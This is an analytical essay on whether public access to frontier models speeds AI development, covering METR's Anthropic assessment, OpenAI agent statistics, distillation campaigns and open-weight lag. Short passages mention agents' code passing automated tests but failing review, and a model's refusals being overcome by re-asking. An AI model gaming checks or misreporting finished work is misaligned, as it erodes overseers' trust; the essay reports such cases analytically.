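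OpenAI might have gained more by waiting than Anthropic did. Anthropic's restraint delayed a launch by only three months because OpenAI was willing to go ahead. If OpenAI had also waited, the next launch would have depended on Anthropic, Google and DeepMind, which were all holding back their chatbots. Anthropic was waiting for the best public models to come closer to Claude, which would have happened more slowly without ChatGPT. But OpenAI may not have known this, and if it feared that a rival was about to launch, it had a reason to go first.

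Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He wanted to change the incentives so that careful companies didn't lose customers to careless ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic stopped trying to stay behind the best public models. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public at the time.

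Anthropic still sometimes holds back. The Indian Express reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, citing its 2026 share prospectus. But Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He says it also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to improve their own successors.

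## Whether the research speed-up goes to the public or to the leading laboratories

A laboratory can use its own model for research whether or not it sells access to it. Public access should therefore be credited only with any speed-up that would disappear if the public couldn't use the model. That includes speed-up from what outsiders do with the model and from whatever the laboratory gains from their use.

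Suppose a laboratory's private use of its models makes AI development 1.6 times as fast, and public access raises this to 1.7 times. Public access then speeds up development by a factor of 1.7/1.6, or about 1.06. If dangerous AI would be ten years away with private use alone, public access brings it about seven months closer. Crediting public access with the whole factor of 1.7 would mistakenly put the figure at about four years.

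### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about private use is the METR assessment from which Brinton took his chart of internal and public models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. METR published the results on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave the researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. The researchers also interviewed staff.

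METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very uncertain and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

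METR was confident that computing power didn't explain the acceleration. The computing power Anthropic used to train its models was growing, but no faster than before October 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers other possible causes, such as a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. These might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Progress also sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which suggested that AI was the cause.

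METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would be about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of roughly 1.6. Public access to Claude affects this speed-up only through the revenue that pays for the research.

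The staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

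In interviews, researchers told METR that AI mostly sped up their own work and made few important contributions by itself, though they saw signs that this would soon change. One said Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Researchers can now test ideas that will probably fail and that once wouldn't have been worth a week of somebody's time.

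People outside Anthropic had little chance to notice how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it reaches a threshold where AI doubles the pace of its research progress. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed the threshold, basing this partly on what it expects from its next models.

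### How solid the estimate is

The philosopher Toby Ord infers a smaller speed-up from the index. He attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, caused by an unusually large training run. He calculates that, without that jump, progress has been about 1.4 times as fast as before. Applying METR's 80% to that figure would mean that AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.3 times as fast.

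| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (possibly 1.3 or 3) | Infobae |
| Growth of the AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) | The Indian Express |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| Ord's reading of the index | 1.4 times | Rodriguez |

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence made it take the estimate more seriously, which is a reason to give its judgement some weight, but outsiders can't check that evidence. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible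 interpretations and that METR's team disagreed about it.

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and nearly every version still showed a doubling. These checks can't correct for the fact that all the benchmarks consist of tasks a computer can easily grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's improvement may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models.

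METR also depends on the companies it assesses. It takes no payment from them, but they give it free use of their models and decide what it may see. Mother Jones reports that one co-author turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must withdraw.

OpenAI's experience suggests that good coding agents don't automatically double a laboratory's pace. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index shows its best models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. These figures suggest an increase of less than a fifth, though they aren't a proper before-and-after comparison because they come from different versions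 of the index and cover overlapping periods. If Anthropic was partly catching up, both companies' results could be right.

### The part played by unreleased models

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the models Anthropic has sold are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, so someone who looked only at those models could reasonably doubt that there was a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's internal models make the single-jump account much harder to defend. They are also why METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

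Three recent unreleased Anthropic models, which METR identified as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, can't have caused most of the acceleration, although The Indian Express describes them as the systems behind it. The acceleration began in October 2025, and Anthropic finished training the first of these models in July 2026 and the last in September or October. For at least the first nine months, Anthropic's staff must have relied on earlier models, some of which customers could also use, either immediately or after a delay.

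At first, much of the speed-up probably came from tools similar to those on sale, so researchers at other companies could have had some of the same benefit. As the best internal models moved ahead of the public ones, more of the benefit would have stayed inside Anthropic. The 80% estimate covers the use of both public and internal models, so it doesn't show how much slower the company would have been if its staff had used only the public version of Claude.

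A manager at OpenAI has said that the company benefited from having a model before its customers did. Just after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, posted that the model was probably "our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post, in which he said that the team had brought some plans forward by six months and would present the results at the company's autumn developer conference instead of in the middle of 2027. However, he was promoting a new product, and the plans may have been for software features rather than research on stronger models.

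His remark also implies that the advantage shrank when Astra went on sale, because competitors' programmers could then use the same model. Their part of the speed-up does depend on public access.

### What Anthropic kept from its rivals

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

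If McCandlish is right, competitors don't yet know everything Anthropic has learned about using AI for research. Anthropic was already selling Claude when it considered this information worth protecting, so competitors can't have learned it simply by buying the model. This suggests that knowing how to organise research around a model is a separate advantage from having access to it, and spreads more slowly. Liberty similarly says that companies may get more use from a slightly weaker model they have built into all their work than from a stronger one they haven't learned to use.

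However, customers can work out some of this without leaked reports, for example that an agent can try ten ideas at once. Wide access gives thousands of organisations a chance to find good ways of working with agents, and they may publish what they find.

McCandlish's reason also casts some doubt on Paul Christiano's argument that publishing tells the people pushing hardest for progress little they don't already know. That may still be true of test results, but it seems less likely to be true of the methods one laboratory has used to speed up its research, at least in that laboratory's opinion.

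### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its researchers use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents finish a research task without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may be due to researchers handing over different tasks, and not only to better models.

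The agents are good at monitoring experiments but much less reliable at building what the experiments need. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write the code that serves a model to users. The Russian report gives a 29% success rate for creating the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, researchers also complained that apparently finished work could contain serious mistakes.

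OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's people and 30% of its computing. Someone who would give up 40% of the team thinks the remaining 60% with agents can do at least as much as the whole team without them, which would make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. The same reasoning gives 1.4 for computing. The choice was hypothetical, but the answers come much closer to METR's estimate than Anthropic's Slack polls do.

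People still supplied most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Yet in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

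Outsiders would struggle to use agents on this scale, even with the same model. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. OpenAI pays only for the computing, which probably costs much less. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that OpenAI's researchers have something like 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users. He gives no calculation, but a graduate student with a monthly subscription clearly has much less than an OpenAI employee.

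### What trials with ordinary developers found

In the most careful early test of ordinary use, a randomised trial METR ran in the first half of 2025, developers of open-source software took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI than on tasks where they were not (METR, 2025). The developers nevertheless believed AI was making them faster, which is a good reason to distrust the 12-fold estimates from Anthropic's staff.

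METR also gave an AI agent a small set of the tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. A developer who uses such an agent saves time writing code, then spends some of that time checking and fixing it. A study that counts only lines of code or tests passed doesn't measure the time spent on checks and fixes.

A follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the new recruits about 4% less time with AI, within a range from 15% less to 9% more, which is consistent with a modest gain or none. METR thought AI probably was speeding developers up by then, but that the experiment missed many of the people and tasks it helped most. Developers who rely on an agent for a task are unlikely to submit that task to a trial that may require them to do it without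 AI.

The two trials show that giving many people access to an assistant doesn't necessarily produce a large speed-up. If the same was true of AI researchers outside the laboratories in 2025, wide access to that year's assistants did little to speed up AI development through their work. However, open-source programming isn't AI research, and neither trial shows how much the agents of late 2026 help. Better agents could have increased the effect since 2025.

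### From faster code to faster research

Writing code is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, half of them spent on programming. If an agent makes the programming eight times as fast, it takes 2.5 hours instead of 20, and the whole project takes 22.5 hours. The researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time, she would be only twice as fast, because she would still have to choose the question, design the experiment and interpret the result.

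Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code. Anthropic had reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. The researcher in the example above finishes projects at most twice as fast, and so can use at most twice as much code if each project needs the same amount. An eightfold increase suggests that Anthropic's staff have changed how they work and now do research that uses more code. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have made each researcher more than twice as productive in every economic model he considered.

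If research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work, then eight times as much code, with other work unchanged, gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. This assumes that new lines of code are as useful as old ones. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is equivalent to a fourfold one, and output doubles. If each line they write is worth a quarter of an old one, output rises by about 40%.

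Kwa states this assumption and says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. OpenAI has also warned that more code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The assumption looks weakest for agents that try many ideas and discard most of them, because they produce a lot of code for every useful result.

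A laboratory's progress may also speed up less than its researchers do, because experiments need chips. If progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments, and only researchers' work increases, to 2.8 times as much, progress is about 1.7 times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that its researchers had been using Codex more and had also received more computing, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. Computing could become a tighter limit as agents remove other limits. METR found no sign that limited computing would stop Anthropic's progress within a year, but METR's researchers had changed their minds about possible limits several times and weren't confident.

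### When the speed-up feeds on itself

Better AI helps researchers build better AI, but progress doesn't always keep accelerating as a result, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note METR published in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new model of how AI may speed up AI research. They ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

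Suppose each doubling of AI capability needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and a laboratory's staff and computing stay the same. If AI doesn't help with the research, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last. If each doubling also makes research 1.3 times as productive, each one still takes longer than the last, but by a smaller factor. Doublings get shorter only if each one makes research more than 1.5 times as productive.

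| Research productivity gained with each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1.3 times | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| 1.8 times | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |

AI makes a large difference in the second row, yet progress is still slowing down. A laboratory could therefore get substantial help from AI without being at the start of an explosion. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace doesn't show which row is closest to reality, because the company's computing power has also been growing.

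All three rows could describe a single company that sells nothing, as long as somebody pays for its chips. Its own models do the work, so closing the public chatbot wouldn't stop the loop. Liberty asks whether a laboratory's private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". In the bottom row, the public falls further behind even if the laboratory always releases its models after the same delay, because the doublings get shorter. A delay of 105 days, roughly the wait for a public model as strong as Mythos, is 29% of the time the first doubling takes but 41% of the time the third takes.

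### What laboratories gain from the public

Customers' conversations can help a laboratory improve its models. When a user corrects a mistake or gives up on a task, the developer learns about a weakness that its own testers may have missed. OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing ChatGPT. But Anthropic trained the first Claude before it had any public users, and thought it good enough that releasing it could start a race. And the progress METR measured was on well-specified tasks, where a computer can grade a model's attempts without customers' help. User data may matter more for work that has no clear right answer.

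For AI research in particular, employees are probably a better source of data than the public. By October, a typical OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work every day. OpenAI can see where these agents succeed and fail on real research, whether or not it sells Codex to anyone else.

Outsiders also build tools that laboratories can copy. In 2023, an independent developer built AutoGPT on OpenAI's API, an early attempt at the kind of agent that laboratories now sell. AutoGPT shows that outsiders can try an idea early, but not that the laboratories would have been slow to think of it themselves. In a smaller example, OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to classify its agents' research work. The framework helped OpenAI measure its progress, but OpenAI would hardly have needed a public chatbot to obtain it.

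The evidence is somewhat better for ideas. Several people using GPT-3, some of them outside the laboratories, independently discovered chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning. The technique later became central to the laboratories' strongest systems. But this discovery came when laboratories had far fewer researchers and no AI agents to try ideas for them. OpenAI's staff now credit humans with most of the central ideas in its recent models, but have not said how many of those ideas came from published papers.

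An outsider's paper also supports the claim only if she needed public access to write it. A laboratory could instead give a few thousand academics accounts through a research programme and still read everything they published. Laboratories share their own ideas less freely, as Anthropic's redactions show.

The clearest case of a speed-up that depends on sales may be a laboratory using a rival's assistant. Liberty mentions a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Meta would presumably not pay so much if its own models were as useful to its programmers, though much of their work has nothing to do with building stronger AI. Meta's gain is the difference in usefulness between Claude and the best model it could use instead. Anthropic could remove that gain by refusing to sell to Meta, while keeping its chatbot open to everyone else.

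## Whether access lets more developers build powerful systems

Meta already had the chips and engineers to train large models before it began paying for Claude. The worry is that wide access will let organisations without these resources become developers too, which would raise the chance that some developer is careless. This worry is justified only if an assistant can supply enough of what those organisations lack.

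### What a developer needs

*Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper in favour of publicly funded AI, describes what developers need besides chips to build a modern model. Pre-training requires web-scale data and engineers who can divide the work across a supercomputer and keep it running. Post-training requires further methods and user feedback, which companies often keep private.

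An assistant can't replace the chips, though it may help a developer use them more efficiently. It does more to replace skilled people. Tan and colleagues say that coding agents can substantially speed up small open-source projects and help people reproduce code from research papers. Large training runs are harder, and OpenAI's own agents completed only 35% of the assignments that asked them to launch one. An assistant can also explain published methods, but it can't reveal a secret that its developer kept out of its training data. It may help most with data, because its answers can serve as training examples for another model.

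Europe's experience suggests that chips are the hardest of these to do without. Tan and colleagues list several publicly funded teams that trained working models for languages other than English, but Europe had divided its public computing among so many projects that none had enough for a frontier model. Chinese companies have a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

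Access can discourage people from building models. A company that can rent a frontier model for a few dollars has little reason to spend millions building a worse one. If the laboratories withheld their models, more companies and governments might decide they needed their own.

Publicity about an AI assistant can encourage new developers even if they can't use it. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that ChatGPT appeared a month after the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips. Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China, and laboratories there scrambled to release their own models. News of ChatGPT could have prompted this even if no one in China could sign up.

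### How a capability spreads

Training gets cheaper even for developers who never use an assistant. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains who benefits when training gets cheaper.

In their model, a developer spends an amount of money, i, on training. The price and speed of chips, f_h, determine how much computation the money buys. The efficiency of the training methods, f_a, determines how good a model that computation produces. They give the formula in an extended version, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023):

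p = f_a(f_h(i))

where p is the model's performance. Chips and methods both improve over time. A developer therefore needs less money to reach a fixed level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model each time, which they call the performance effect.

One scenario has three kinds of developer: large ones that try to advance the frontier, companies that train models on more modest budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. As training gets cheaper, the large developers reach a new capability first. The smaller companies reach it later, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the large developers have moved on to something better, so they stay ahead even as more people become able to build any given system.

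The leaders can lose this advantage when better performance stops being useful. A model that already reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy gains little from extra computing power, so everyone else can catch up. But in competitive uses such as algorithmic trading, even a tiny lead can be very valuable.

If AI systems become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, a leading developer can't protect people just by staying ahead. Pilz and colleagues point out that a careful leader might recognise that a model is uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, but training would keep getting cheaper until a less careful developer could build a similar one.

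Under the model's assumptions, every developer benefits equally from better methods, but the leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, and almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. According to the extended version, such secrets now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discovery.

### How much time wide access could save

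Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, one hundredth of what the leader has now. If better methods cut the computing power needed for any given level of performance by a factor of g each year, the developer reaches the leader's current performance after ln(100)/ln(g) years. The table shows the results of this calculation, which is not a forecast.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency (g) | Time to reach the leader's present level |
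|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years |

If wide access raised the yearly improvement in methods from 3-fold to 4-fold, the small developer would get there about 10 months sooner. That would be a large effect, because progress in methods would be 26% faster. In the previous section's hypothetical example, public access made AI development only about 6% faster, which would save the small developer about three months. Adding chips could help it more than either, saving about 19 months if it doubled its computing every year while methods improved 3-fold.

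The 6-fold rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The paper modelled capability, C, as C = k log F + b, where F is the computing used for training and b represents the quality of the methods. It estimated that k was 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

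This estimate is very uncertain, because only three families of models, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data to calculate k, and they gave different values. The possible values run from 1 to 50. If the true value were 1, methods wouldn't be improving at all and the small developer would never catch up. An estimate using only the models with the best methods gave a rate of about 9, with a range from 3 to 40, and the table's slowest rate is at the bottom of that range. Outsiders' methods could also improve more slowly than those at the frontier if laboratories keep their improvements secret.

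### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation could save a developer more time than general help with research, because it copies results that another company has already paid for. The developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers instead of paying people to write example answers.

Any assistant that people can use can be copied to some extent, because other developers can train models on its replies. Those replies might contain working code, an explanation of a proof, or the steps an agent took to finish a task, and another model can learn to produce similar ones. But the replies don't contain the weights. The copy mostly learns to answer the kinds of question its developer thought to ask, and a smaller model may be unable to reproduce everything a larger one does. The replies also don't reveal how the original developer trained its model, so a company that copies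 the model doesn't learn from them how to build its successor.

Laboratories distill their own large models into cheaper ones for customers, but object when competitors distill those models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach.

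Such copying is cheap compared with training a frontier model. If those 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would cost about $1.3 million at Anthropic's current price for Fable 5.2's output. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023. However, a company that copies a model must still pay for the computing to train its own.

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a US House committee, accusing DeepSeek of efforts to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it was accusing seven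 Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report, gives a figure of 151 million exchanges for a single Alibaba operation.

These figures come from companies that would benefit if governments restricted their Chinese rivals. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't responded publicly when Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* appeared in February. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has since warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Mint says that American companies commonly use the same methods to train their lesser models cheaply, and Computer Weekly notes that American developers also face accusations of training on other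 people's data without permission.

Closing the public chatbot would only partly prevent copying. Anthropic already had regional restrictions, and the accused companies allegedly got around them. Martindale suggests that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but that it's much harder to stop a rival from buying conversations other people have had with a model. Even if Anthropic sold only to vetted businesses, some of them would put Claude in products for the public, and those conversations could be sold too. Competitors could also copy a different laboratory's model. Restrictions may still make copying slower and more expensive, but a laboratory can rule out this kind of copying only by letting no outsider see the model's answers.

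### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the best public evidence of how far other developers trail the leaders, since anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's capability index was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

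The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured a similar lag in hacking ability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

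| What was compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, models released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, models released by June 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |

The general gap widened slightly while the gap in hacking narrowed, so capabilities don't all follow one trend. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the overall gap at four to eight months and said it had narrowed over two years.

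Public benchmarks may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The post also cautions that private tests may make open-weight models look worse than they are, because the companies that run the models for these tests may run them badly.

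These comparisons also leave out models that laboratories have not released. The public waited three and a half months for a model as good as Mythos, which Anthropic's staff already had. With the same delay, a developer four months behind the best public model would be about seven and a half months behind Anthropic's staff.

Even so, four months is a short time. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, including several from the leading American companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the best model was more than four months ahead of the tenth best. The newest open-weight models also seem useful for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi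 K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

A graduate student who lost access to Claude could therefore download an open-weight model about as good as the best public models from four to eight months earlier. This weakens the case for closing hosted assistants, unless the makers of open-weight models depend on those assistants to keep up.

### What explains the catching up

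General progress in training methods seems too slow to explain such a short lag by itself. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and DeepSeek released an updated version of R1 three months later. Epoch gives both models a score of about 142 on its index, but estimates that R1 took an eighth of the computing power to train. An eightfold saving would take about 14 months if methods improved 6-fold a year, and almost two years if they improved 3-fold a year.

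Distillation could account for some of the difference. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates of progress because such models benefit from computing that their own training figures don't include. But the comparison doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied anybody. Epoch's figure for Claude is an estimate, and Anthropic may have used more computing than it needed. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, also scored 141 with little more computing than R1. OpenAI could have distilled it from its own larger models or found a way to train it with less computing.

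Methods also spread without distillation. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October of that year was a reasoning model, including one from Google, which had plenty of chips, data and researchers. Competitors can therefore adopt a working idea within months, whether they read about it, hire someone who knows it or work it out themselves.

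Developers behind the frontier may also have better chips than outsiders think. Mint, citing Reuters, reports that the Trump administration believed DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, in violation of export controls. If so, some of the progress credited to efficient training or copying may come from extra computing power.

In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested K3's ability to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, it was far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*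 suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did worse on this test.

That would make sense if Moonshot had relied heavily on copying. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models for hacking, from the public, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked much hacking work, so there were fewer good answers to copy. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models on general sale. However, GPT-5.5 was also on general sale, and its jump in hacking ability was comparable to Mythos Preview's. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking than into the skills its customers pay for.

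The available evidence doesn't show how much of the catching up comes from distillation, shared methods or the followers' own work. This matters if a leading laboratory wants to pause. If its rivals mostly copy, they may stall near its last public model because they'll have nothing better to copy. If they mostly make their own discoveries, they could catch up about four months into a pause and then overtake it. Distillation therefore helps developers stay close behind a leader more than it helps them replace one.

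### Whether newcomers take less care

The followers seem to take less care to prevent misuse. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI could usually get an answer by asking again. K3 helped with attacks without any refusals. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This seems plausible, since a developer can copy useful answers without copying the refusals, but it is a competitor's accusation, not a measurement.

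Some of the difference comes from publishing the weights, since any developer that does so, even a well-established laboratory, loses control of the model. Tan and colleagues add that open models are often research projects that nobody prepared for wide use, and that volunteers and poorly funded organisations can't sustain the testing and monitoring that safety requires. These problems apply more to small teams than to a company as large as Alibaba.

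A model that refuses to help with hacking isn't necessarily aligned, though. These tests measure what a model will do for a malicious user, but reveal little about whether it would deceive its developer or resist correction. They also don't show how carefully DeepSeek or Moonshot monitor the models they use internally.

The leading companies' record gives no reason to assume that they have this under control. It includes the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic report that understated how much the company's research had sped up. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and both companies let METR examine some of their work, which gives outsiders at least some way to check their claims.

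The companies with the most computing power will probably reach a dangerous level of capability first, so their care matters most at the beginning. If they succeed in building a safe system, or decide not to build a dangerous one, the standards of the developers behind them will matter more over time. Pilz and colleagues note that a coordinated pause works best while only a few developers have the capability in question. By mid-2026, the leaders had only four to seven months before an open-weight model caught up on AISI's hacking tests.

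## What safety research and public oversight gain from wide access

Good AI assistants might help safety researchers get more done in whatever time remains before AI becomes dangerous, and governments might act sooner if voters have seen what AI can do. These gains count in favor of wide access only if a laboratory couldn't have produced them by giving access to a few selected people.

### Assistants as safety researchers

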